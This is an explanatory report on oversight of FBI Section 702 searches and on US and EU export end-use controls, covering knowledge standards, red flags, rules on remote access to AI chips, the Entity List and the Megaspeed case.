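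A query must be intended to retrieve foreign intelligence, use terms reasonably tailored to that purpose, and rest on specific facts that make it reasonably likely to find some. For years, the person who wanted to search mostly decided alone whether a query met these conditions. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that Justice Department reviewers saw improper searches increase sharply from about 2016 and attributed many to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the program, held that the FBI's procedures, as the bureau applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The bureau changed its systems and training in 2019, but reviewers still found significant violations in 2020 and 2021.

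Locke Step reports in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, that a court counted more than 278,000 improper searches in its opinion of April 2022. The people searched for included protesters arrested after the murder of George Floyd, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

The number of improper searches is much larger than the number of bad decisions, because FBI staff could run a "batch job" that searched for many terms at once. One person's mistake could create thousands of violations, and the donor searches may have come from a single decision. If so, the bureau's staff look less lawless but the tool looks more dangerous, because one careless employee could do what once took a whole office.

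### The 2024 list of sensitive queries

The FBI began requiring advance approval for some sensitive queries in its 2021 and 2022 reforms. In April 2024, Congress wrote that requirement and several others into law in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which also extended Section 702 for two years. An FBI employee now needs someone else's approval before running any query that uses a term identifying a US person, and the law specifies who must approve sensitive queries.

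| What the search term identifies | Who must approve first |
|---|---|
| Any US person | An FBI supervisor or attorney |
| An elected official, an appointee of the president or a governor, a political candidate, a political organization or someone prominent in one, or a media organization or a member of one | The FBI's Deputy Director |
| A religious organization or someone prominent in one | An FBI attorney |
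| Any batch of terms | An FBI attorney |

This list resembles the FBI's list of sensitive subjects but uses a better trigger. The FBI's list may miss a reporter who only received a leaked document. Under the newer list, a query is sensitive if the search term identifies a member of a media organization, whether or not anyone suspects that person of anything. The employee also has to type the term into a computer, which leaves less room for argument about what the search was for. However, the law has no entry for academics, whom the FBI's list partly covers.

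Congress also barred political appointees from approving sensitive queries and batch jobs. This is the only rule in either of the FBI's lists that directly addresses the risk of officials using the bureau against their opponents. Its effect depends on who holds the job that the law names. A Deputy Director who has spent a career in the bureau satisfies both provisions, but if a president gave the post to a political ally, someone would have to decide who signs instead.

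The law requires the Justice Department to audit every search for a US person within 180 days, and the FBI to write down the facts that justify each search. If the FBI searches for a member of Congress, it must promptly notify that member and the congressional leadership. With limited exceptions, staff may not search the data solely for evidence of a crime.

### Fewer searches and fewer recorded mistakes

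The FBI carried out 119,383 searches for Americans' information in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The 2025 total was about a third higher than the 2024 total, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described as a slight increase, but still 94% below the 2022 total.

Recorded compliance improved as well. In October 2025, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the widespread improper searching of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped. Most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that a March 2026 government fact sheet put compliance at 98.9%, and that the inspector general's figure for the year to April 2025 was 98.6%.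 At 98.9% compliance, about 80 of the searches in 2025 would have been improper.

The 2024 law can't explain the whole drop in searches, because the number was already falling before it passed. The investigators also found that some earlier changes had been effective. One reform they examined made staff opt in to including Section 702 data in a search. Such a change prevents accidental violations without requiring staff to understand the legal standard any better, and it probably also explains part of the drop.

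Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the investigators they worried that staff had become too cautious and might be failing to run searches they should run, which could cause the bureau to miss a serious threat. The investigators didn't try to establish why searches had fallen, so this concern remains untested. The log doesn't record searches that staff decided were too much trouble to run.

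There are also reasons to doubt that the improvement will last. The investigators could examine only one year under the new law. The FBI's internal auditing office, which Attorney General William Barr ordered the bureau to create in 2020, had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that it would become part of another division, and its head resigned the next month. Justice Department lawyers were reviewing all the same searches, which made some of the office's work redundant, but the investigators wanted both bodies to continue. They pointed out that oversight had brought the earlier abuses to light.

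### The filter that didn't count as a search

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved another year of collection and, in the same ruling, objected to a tool that analysts were using to look at Americans' messages. The ruling is still secret, so what is publicly known comes from press reports. According to IBTimes UK, Wired reported that certain filters let analysts access Americans' communications without the approval, written justification and records that the 2024 law requires. The New York Times reported that the court ordered the government to rebuild the filters.

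Details are scarce, but the tool seems to have worked roughly as follows. An analyst searches for a foreign target, which needs no special approval, and gets a large set of messages, including some to or from Americans. The analyst then filters the results to show only messages involving one person, who may be an American. If so, the filtered results are much the same as a search for the American's name would have returned, but the system doesn't log a new search because the analyst has only narrowed the results of an earlier one.

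The court reportedly held that narrowing the results to one American's messages amounts to a search for that person. The Justice Department was appealing, and no outcome has become public. The department may have a reasonable argument, since the government had lawfully collected the messages, the analyst had lawfully retrieved them, and an analyst reading the results by hand would come across the same American without breaking any rule. But the 2024 law is meant to stop officials from picking out an American without a reason and a second person's consent, and the filter lets them do that.

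The opinion piece *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* in Homeland Security News Wire argues that the FBI, CIA and NSA avoided audits this way, because reviewers never saw searches that no one had logged. The yearly totals would also leave them out. It isn't clear from the reports whether anyone intended this. A software designer could have added the filter to help analysts deal with long lists of results.

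The filter makes the 98.9% figure much less informative, because that figure covers only the searches that the FBI logged. If, hypothetically, FBI staff had used the filter on Americans 1,000 times in 2025, always without approval, adding those uses to the 7,413 recorded searches would reduce compliance to about 87%. The true number of uses could be ten or 10,000. The government issued its fact sheet eight days after the court's ruling, and Wired found that none of the seven fact sheets the government released that month mentioned the problem.

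The law gave the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence until 13 September to declassify the ruling or publish a summary, but they did neither. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained in a letter of 26 October that the administration seemed to want Congress to renew Section 702 without knowing what the court had found.

### Whether Congress renewed Section 702

Congress passed only two short extensions of the law in 2026. In April the House rejected a five-year extension that made some changes to the law, then blocked an 18-month extension that made none, according to *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (Kim, 2026). It then approved an extension to 30 April, and on that day Congress passed another for 45 days.

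The House had by then passed a longer-term bill that would have kept Section 702 until April 2029. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* lists its terms. Supervisors can currently approve searches for US persons, but the bill would have required approval from FBI attorneys. The office of the Director of National Intelligence would have conducted monthly reviews of all such searches, and anyone who knowingly broke the rules could have faced criminal penalties. The bill also included an unrelated ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill.

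On 11 June the House rejected another short extension of Section 702 by 198 votes to 218. Most Democrats opposed it because President Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, the acting Director of National Intelligence. Some Republicans objected that the extension didn't require warrants. Section 702 lapsed the next day.

Collection continued because the law lets the court's yearly approval remain in effect until it expires. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The FBI's search rules probably remain in effect too, since the court reviews and approves them every year. In November the Attorney General and the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law, and some senators wanted to attach the measure to the annual defense bill. Negotiators had not settled the question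 by 18 November.

The main disagreement is about warrants. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January that it would be a mistake to demand a separate warrant for information the government had already collected for intelligence purposes. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that intelligence officials also say a warrant rule would make the tool less effective. But in November the Brennan Center, the ACLU and more than 20 other groups signed a letter asking Congress to require a warrant for searches of Americans' communications and to stop agencies from buying Americans' data from brokers. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* describes the letter, which lists donors, protesters, journalists and members of Congress among the people the government has searched for.

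A warrant would move the decision outside the FBI, which none of the approvals in the 2024 law do. It would also leave better evidence, a point Locke Step makes about the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, an adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. An inspector general could find 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications because agents had set out their claims in sworn documents, and an FBI lawyer who had altered an email pleaded guilty. Opponents of a warrant rule cite the case to show that judges don't help, because a judge approved the applications despite the errors. The log entry for a query gives an investigator less to check than a sworn application does, and an analyst who used the filter may have left no entry at all.

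## How export rules turn on the exporter's knowledge of the end use

Many export rules depend on what the seller knows about the buyer's plans before the goods leave, because officials rarely have a record of how the goods are used afterward. A pump sold abroad ends up in somebody else's factory, and the government that allowed the sale may never see it again. By contrast, the FBI runs its searches on its own computers, so an auditor can read the log.

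### Why a list of goods was not enough

Export controls began as lists of goods. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the main list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each entry sets technical limits, such as the accuracy of a machine tool or the speed of a chip. Anyone with a product's data sheet can compare the product with the entries, check the destination, and learn whether the sale needs a licence.

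In the 1980s Iraq got around such lists. It used a great deal of equipment from Western companies to make chemical weapons and to work on nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. Its buyers ordered through front companies and described chemical weapons plants as pesticide factories. Much of what they bought was ordinary industrial machinery that no list mentioned. Governments lengthened their lists in response, but a nerve gas plant needs pumps, valves and pipes like any other chemical plant, and listing them all would have meant licensing a large share of industrial trade.

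By December 1990, the United States already restricted the sale of ordinary goods for nuclear weapons work. That month it announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the same approach to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. The European Union adopted a similar rule in 1994.

These are catch-all controls. The American ones cover goods leaving American ports, American goods already abroad, foreign goods with enough controlled American content, and some foreign goods made with American technology, according to *EAR Part 744*, a set of Commerce Department training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues.

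### The end uses in Part 744

The American catch-all controls are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. The table is based on the text of BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), and the country details come from the slides.

| End use | Goods covered | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosives, nuclear work outside international inspection, and some fuel processing even under inspection | Any | Everywhere except 22 countries, mostly US allies |
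| Missiles and drones that deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Any | Everywhere, except for the nuclear forces of NATO's nuclear powers |
| Other missiles and drones with a range of 300 km or more | Any | 22 places, including China, Israel, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Any | Everywhere |
| Military use, or a military buyer | Any for Russia and Belarus; listed types for the others | Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
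| Military intelligence | Any | Ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Supercomputers, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Varies with the end use | Mainly China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo |

The weapons entries in the table cover any goods because the end use is so dangerous that even a cheap part matters. The military entry is more selective. If an exporter learns that a Chinese naval shipyard will use its office chairs, the rule on military end uses doesn't apply, because chairs aren't among the listed types. The rule would apply if the shipyard were Russian. Besides soldiers, "military end user" includes the national police and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses.

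The newest entries concern computing. BIS introduced end-use controls on advanced chips and supercomputers in October 2022. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that China was seeking advanced computing for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

Not knowing the end use usually helps the exporter, but two entries reverse this. An exporter who knows that goods are for a rocket or drone in one of the 22 places, but can't find out its range, still needs a licence. The same is true of certain chipmaking goods bound for a Chinese factory when the exporter can't tell whether it makes advanced chips. The drafters could require a licence in these cases because the exporter already knows something fairly suspicious. Trade would stop if exporters also needed a licence for every pump whose end use they didn't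 know.

Part 744 also restricts the activities of "US persons", even when no American goods are involved. The term includes American citizens wherever they live, American companies with their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. Without a licence, they may not support the weapons programmes that the rules describe or military intelligence in the listed countries. Support includes shipping or brokering foreign goods, and performing any contract, service or job that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the prohibited use, so a consultant can break the rule just by giving advice. This is a lower threshold than the one for most goods, where the exporter must know that the item "will be used" for the prohibited purpose.

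### What counts as knowledge

The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, as well as certainty. If certainty were required, almost no exporter would have knowledge, since buyers who are building weapons don't say so. Officials and courts may infer awareness of a high probability when a person consciously disregarded facts they had or wilfully avoided finding out.

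An exporter consciously disregards a fact if, for example, the customer's email mentions a missile factory and the exporter ships anyway. An exporter wilfully avoids facts by telling the sales staff not to ask what the product is for. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and warns companies in its guidance not to cut off information that would normally reach them.

The guidance also limits the duty. When nothing about an order looks wrong, the exporter may generally rely on what the customer says and needn't investigate further. The duty to ask begins with a warning sign, or "red flag". These are the general ones on the official list:

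- the customer or its agent is reluctant to say what the product is for;
- the product doesn't suit the customer's business, as when a small bakery orders several advanced lasers;
- the product doesn't suit the technical level of the country it is going to;
- the customer has little or no business background;
- the customer offers cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance;
- the customer doesn't know how the product performs but wants it anyway;
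- the customer declines routine installation, training or maintenance;
- delivery dates are vague, or the destination is out of the way;
- the final destination is a freight forwarder, which only moves goods for others;
- the shipping route makes no sense for the product and destination;
- the packaging doesn't match the shipping method or destination;
- the buyer is evasive about whether the product will stay in the country or go on to another.

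An exporter that sees a warning sign must look for an explanation, though the sign doesn't itself create a licence requirement. The explanation is often innocent. For example, a customer may have no business background because it is a new company. If the exporter can't find an innocent explanation, it should hold the shipment and either drop the sale or take the matter to BIS.

This trigger has an advantage over the forecasts that the life-sciences rules require, because the exporter can ask someone who knows what the pump is for, whereas nobody knows whether a virus that doesn't exist yet would spread easily. However, that person may be lying. The guidance helps exporters catch careless liars, whose stories don't fit their orders, but a patient buyer can read the same published list and avoid every item on it.

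### "Is informed" letters

The government sometimes knows about a risk that the exporter doesn't, so most sections of Part 744 let BIS inform a company that a particular sale, or any sale of specified items to a particular buyer, needs a licence. BIS can do this when there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will go to a prohibited use. Exporters call the notice an "is informed" letter.

Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give the notice. It can be oral, but a signed letter must follow within two working days. If the goods are already on their way, the shipment must stop until the company has a licence. BIS can also inform everyone at once by publishing a notice or adding a buyer to a public list such as the Entity List.

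Under most of these provisions, BIS need only find an unacceptable risk, whereas the exporter's duty depends on knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability. The government can therefore act on weaker evidence than would oblige a company to act, and it needn't reveal intelligence to the company. An exporter that has received no letter must still follow the ordinary rule.

In August 2022 the government told Nvidia in such a notice that it would need licences to export its A100 and H100 chips, then among the best for AI, to China and Russia. The public found out because Nvidia told its investors. BIS published general rules on advanced chips about six weeks later, so the letter served as a quick, temporary entry until the permanent one was ready. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor may keep selling a similar product until it gets its own letter.

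In June 2026, US officials also used export controls to order Anthropic to limit foreign access to its AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*.

### A pump, one fact at a time

Suppose that an American company makes a small stainless-steel pump that is on no control list. A trading company in Dubai orders four.

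1. The trader gives a business address, accepts normal terms and is on no list of restricted buyers. Traders resell things, so the order isn't odd in itself. The exporter doesn't need a licence.
2. The exporter asks who will use the pumps, and the trader won't say. This is a warning sign. The sale still doesn't need a licence, but the exporter should not ship until it has an explanation.
3. The trader names a fertilizer plant in another country. The exporter telephones the plant, which has never heard of the order. The trader then names an agricultural institute instead.
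4. The institute declines help with installation and can't say what liquid the pumps will move. Something is clearly wrong, but it could be tax evasion or theft. The exporter would be foolish to ship, though it may not yet have knowledge of any end use in Part 744.
5. An engineer at the company finds a government report that links the institute to a chemical weapons programme. The exporter is now aware of a high probability, and the sale needs a licence. BIS will refuse it if the pumps would make a material contribution to the weapons.

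If the plant in step 3 had confirmed the order, the exporter could have shipped the pumps without a licence. The rules set no percentage to separate step 4 from step 5, and two careful compliance officers might draw the line in different places. This vagueness matters less than that of the thresholds in the 2026 gain-of-function policy, because both officers would already have stopped the shipment in step 2 and could ask BIS for advice.

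Other facts would change the result sooner. If BIS had sent a letter after step 1, the exporter would have needed a licence even if it knew nothing bad about the buyer. If a manager had told staff after step 2 to stop asking questions, an investigator could treat that instruction as wilful avoidance, even though nobody at the company saw the report. And if the pumps were German, with no American content, an American broker who arranged the sale in step 5 would still need a licence, because the sale would support a chemical weapons programme.

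When staff use an unreleased model internally, they do so on the AI developer's own systems, so the developer can read their requests, while the pump company relies on a trader's description. But what staff intend to do with the model's answers may be as hard to establish as what happens to the pump.

### The European Union's version

The EU's current regulation on dual-use exports took effect in September 2021, and national authorities run the system. Its general catch-all covers unlisted goods for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, for military use in countries under an arms embargo, and for use as parts in illegally exported military goods.

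An EU exporter needs authorization once its national authority has informed it that the goods are or may be intended for one of these uses. If the exporter is itself aware of such a use, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether the sale needs authorization, whereas an American exporter who knows about a prohibited use must get a licence. The European system therefore leaves more of the classification to officials. Member states may also require authorization when an exporter only has grounds for suspicion, so the rule can differ between countries.

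The 2021 regulation also added an entry for cyber-surveillance goods, which it defines as dual-use items specially designed to watch people covertly by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. European companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that used them against dissidents, and the existing list didn't cover every such tool. An unlisted tool now needs authorization if the authority tells the exporter that the tool may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. An exporter whose own checks show that a tool is intended for such a use must notify the authority.

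Guidelines from the European Commission in October 2024 interpret "aware" as positive knowledge, so knowing that misuse is possible isn't enough. They add that an exporter must take steps to learn about the use. As written, this standard is narrower than the American one, which counts knowledge of a high probability. The phrase "specially designed" also narrows the entry, because a company that sells general data-analysis software to a secret police force might argue that it designed the software for retailers.

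The cyber-surveillance entry is the closest thing in export law to a rule about illegitimate power, because it covers harm a government may do to its own people. It concerns how the buyer will behave, whereas the weapons entries concern an object the buyer will make. The same phone-interception system can help catch a kidnapper or track a journalist, so an exporter has to judge the buyer's courts and police as well as its order.

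US rules address the same worry mainly through the identity of the buyer. BIS can restrict sales to a named organization because of its human rights record. In July 2024 it proposed broader controls on foreign security forces and, in a companion rule, on military and intelligence buyers. According to Tongele and colleagues, the two proposals drew about 70 comments. Several commenters wanted the limits on US persons to apply only to buyers the government had named. That would have removed the need to judge the buyer, and it would have defeated most of the purpose of a catch-all.

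### The May 2025 guidance on training AI models

Chips raise a problem that pumps don't, because a customer can use a chip without possessing it. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could rent time on them in data centres in other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some AI models. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and issued guidance instead.

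One part of the guidance, a two-page policy statement from BIS (2025), explained when the existing catch-alls might apply to training AI models for companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It described three activities:

- exporting advanced chips to a party such as a data-centre company, knowing that it will use them to train models for those companies;
- letting a data-centre company that already has the chips put them to that use, which counts as a new transfer even if the chips never move;
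- as a US person, providing support or any service, knowing that it will assist such training.

The statement is ambiguous about what the supplier must know. Its introduction refers to knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, while the three descriptions mention only knowledge that the training is for a company from one of those countries. Together, they seem to require knowledge of both, and a supplier will seldom have evidence of how the model will be used. But a cautious lawyer might advise a client to stop once it knows the customer is from one of those countries, because BIS had just said that chips for training AI have the potential to enable those uses. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interprets the May guidance as preparation for cases built on high probability instead of proof of actual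 knowledge.

The statement repeated the warning against self-blinding and added that foreign companies that train such models could be placed on the Entity List even if they had broken no rule. Separate guidance added warning signs for AI chips. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists several, including a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, one that is vague about its parent company, and one with no apparent need for so much computing power. BIS also wanted suppliers to look harder at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the client alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*.

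### What replaced most of it in November 2026

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule caused confusion about an older restriction. Since November 2023, a company based in China had needed a licence to receive advanced chips even at a site in another country. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, to a different section, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, some exporters were unsure for a year whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May.

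BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and adds an end-use control that directly addresses rented computing, section 744.24, which took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in the embargoed countries or Macau. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, which is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

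Under the new control, the supplier has to know who the data centre's customers are and how much computing they get, both of which can be checked. It need not know anything about weapons or military intelligence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies across linked data centres that work as one, so an operator can't escape it by dividing a customer's work among them. A customer could apparently still rent a smaller amount from each of several unconnected centres.

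To claim ignorance in good faith, a supplier must now also ask whether the data centre's customers come from the restricted countries, and BIS expects it to keep records of the answers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) calls a refusal to answer a warning sign, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says it gives the supplier presumptive knowledge of a violation. Under either reading, a supplier that can't get an answer should not ship.

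BIS made an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. Data centres already providing more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get the licence they need to continue.

The rule is clearly worded, but its legal basis is less certain. BIS previously advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, and WilmerHale points out that the bill never became law. BIS now says that the 2023 rule on chips "for" a Chinese company already covered some rented computing, for example where such a company uses more than half of a data centre's capacity. It wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a prohibition that nobody could see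 at the time. The complaint is fair for companies that relied on the earlier advice, but that advice concerned computing services, and BIS can argue that it never approved the export of chips for a Chinese customer's use.

The May 2025 policy statement seems to keep a smaller role. The new control doesn't cover data centres below its computing limit, where the older catch-alls still apply if a supplier knows that a model will serve a weapons programme or military intelligence. The catch-alls still restrict US persons who provide services for training such models. For larger data centres, suppliers no longer have to guess what a customer will do with its model before deciding whether to apply for a licence.

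## How well end-use rules and lists of named buyers have worked

An exporter can look up a buyer's name in a minute, but it can rarely verify what the buyer will do with the goods. Governments therefore publish lists of named buyers alongside their end-use rules. Officials, who may have intelligence that exporters lack, judge the buyer once, and every exporter can then act on that judgement. In the steel pump example, the exporter needed a licence only after an engineer happened to find a report about the agricultural institute. If BIS had listed the institute, the exporter would have known it needed a licence as soon as the trader named the institute.

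The main American list of this kind is the Entity List. BIS started it in 1997 for buyers linked to nuclear proliferation and later widened it to cover threats to national security and foreign policy.

### How a company gets onto the list

A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides whom to list. It needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Tongele and colleagues' examples include supporting terrorists and preventing officials from checking what happened to American goods. The committee doesn't have to show that the company broke a law.

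According to the Federal Register (2025), a majority of the committee can add a company to the list, but removing a company or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote. One department can therefore block a removal but not an addition. Commerce has influence beyond its vote because its representative chairs the committee, circulates the proposals and sets the agenda.

Each entry gives the company's names and address, the goods that need a licence and the policy the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will apply to applications. That policy is often a presumption of denial, but BIS still grants some licences. Its *Annual Report to Congress* counts more than 2,100 licences for listed companies under the Biden administration, most of them for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei, and only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The quarterly average fell from about 130 to about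 five. The report is openly hostile to the previous administration, and a count of licences does not show what the goods were. But according to Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025), a House committee had also concluded in December 2023 that BIS approved most requests to send controlled technology to Chinese companies, even listed ones.

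Diplomacy affects the list too. BIS added 142 entities in 2025, then none from October of that year until 23 November 2026. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the government held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. An exporter who doesn't find a company on the list therefore can't tell whether officials have no concerns about it or have held off listing it.

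### New companies with old owners

A listed company can respond by buying through a company with another name. Until September 2025, a listing covered the company's own branches in the same country but not a "legally distinct" subsidiary, unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. BIS repeatedly published rules to add subsidiaries, but listed companies could still found new ones.

One answer was to list addresses, and in 2024 BIS listed sixteen in Hong Kong and Turkey. The risk-analytics firm Kharon counted more than 1,400 companies at those addresses, according to the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks arms proliferation. Listing an address brings scrutiny to a new shell company there from its first day, but also to any honest business that uses the same office. In October 2025 BIS listed three more addresses, which it linked to a network buying for Iran's missile and drone programmes.

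The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, went much further by automatically extending the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%. As The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains, the rule adds stakes together, so it covers a company that belongs 30% to one listed party and 20% to another. Coverage also passes down through intermediate companies. Because the test is ownership rather than control, a company falls outside the automatic rule if a listed party owns 49% of it and appoints most of its board, although BIS treats such ties as a warning sign.

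BIS copied the 50% test from the Treasury's sanctions rules, which many exporters already followed. But the rule made the list of names less useful, because exporters could no longer tell whether it covered a buyer just by searching for the buyer's name. An exporter that couldn't establish who owned a buyer had to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exception. BIS also warned that exporters could be strictly liable, even if they didn't know about the listed owner. That is harsher than the knowledge standard that governs most end uses, and it would be hardest on exporters whose customers are in countries with secret company registers.

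The rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026, following a trade agreement between the United States and China. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports in exchange. On the day the suspension was due to end, BIS published an extension to 10 January 2027, when the trade truce also ends. BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out, so it will return in January unless BIS acts again. For now, a listed company can again buy through a majority-owned subsidiary that BIS hasn't named.

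### What officials find when they check

BIS also runs end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer either before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and all but 54 took place after shipment, when a visit can reveal a diversion but can't prevent it.

The best evidence on outcomes comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined 676 checks related mainly to Russia and Belarus. A favourable rating means the buyer was using the goods as declared. An unfavourable rating means the official found signs of diversion or another breach. Officials rate a check "unverified" when they can't complete it, for example because the company won't cooperate or isn't at its address.

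| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

The breach rate among these buyers would be about 6% if none of the unverified buyers had broken the rules, and about 20% if all of them had. Neither figure is an estimate for exports in general. BIS specialists are supposed to choose risky shipments to check, which should push the rate above the average, but the auditors found that they chose inconsistently. Most of those interviewed didn't know or didn't use the main guidance on what to target. One looked at transactions up to a year old, while another went back five years. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and officials checked less than 1% of exported items. The unfavourable share rose from about 1% to 7% between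 the two years, which could be due to more diversion or better targeting.

The favourable ratings also deserve some caution. The auditors looked closely at 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the case system. In seven cases the specialists couldn't find any supporting documents, not even the report of the visit.

The follow-up to failed checks may matter more than the ratings. BIS keeps an internal watch list to flag buyers in licence applications for closer scrutiny. Specialists took more than a year to add 23 of the 94 unverified buyers to it and never added 15 others. BIS also publishes an Unverified List, and exporters to a company on it lose access to licence exceptions and must get a signed statement about the end use. Only eight of the 94 checks led to a listing there. An official found that one company had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was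 supposed to be receiving the goods, and recommended adding it to the Unverified List. Nobody nominated it, so other exporters who looked it up would have seen no warning.

BIS agreed with four of the auditors' six recommendations. The inspector general had criticised inconsistent selection in 2020, and BIS had responded with guides that mostly explained how to enter data. The auditors also concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how far the checks improve compliance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, GAO had already complained in 2007 that the government had no systematic way to evaluate whether its export controls worked.

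Adding staff hasn't solved the problem. BIS went from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, but GAO found that it had no long-term plan for how many people it needs. A law passed in 2025 requires BIS to report to Congress every year on end-use checks and on licence applications involving listed companies, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). The reports would help if they gave outcomes as well as totals.

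The State Department runs a similar programme for weapons, called Blue Lantern. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports that more than a third of its closed cases were unfavourable in fiscal year 2024, and the same firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports less than a third in 2025. The drop is not enough evidence for the improvement claimed in the second title, since a different choice of targets could also produce it. Blue Lantern's results are also hard to compare with those of the BIS checks, because the two programmes cover different goods and choose their cases separately.

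### The Megaspeed case

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed bought Nvidia's AI chips, and in 2024 the US Commerce Department began investigating whether it had diverted some to China. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the government's account. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed an executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list the same month.

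BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months later, on 23 November 2026, after news of personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive drew public attention to the case. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that other departments had pushed for a listing but "Commerce had the pen". President Trump said his commerce secretary had been careful not to upset China. During the delay, a seller that relied on the public list would have found nothing against Megaspeed, even though Nvidia had already stopped selling to it.

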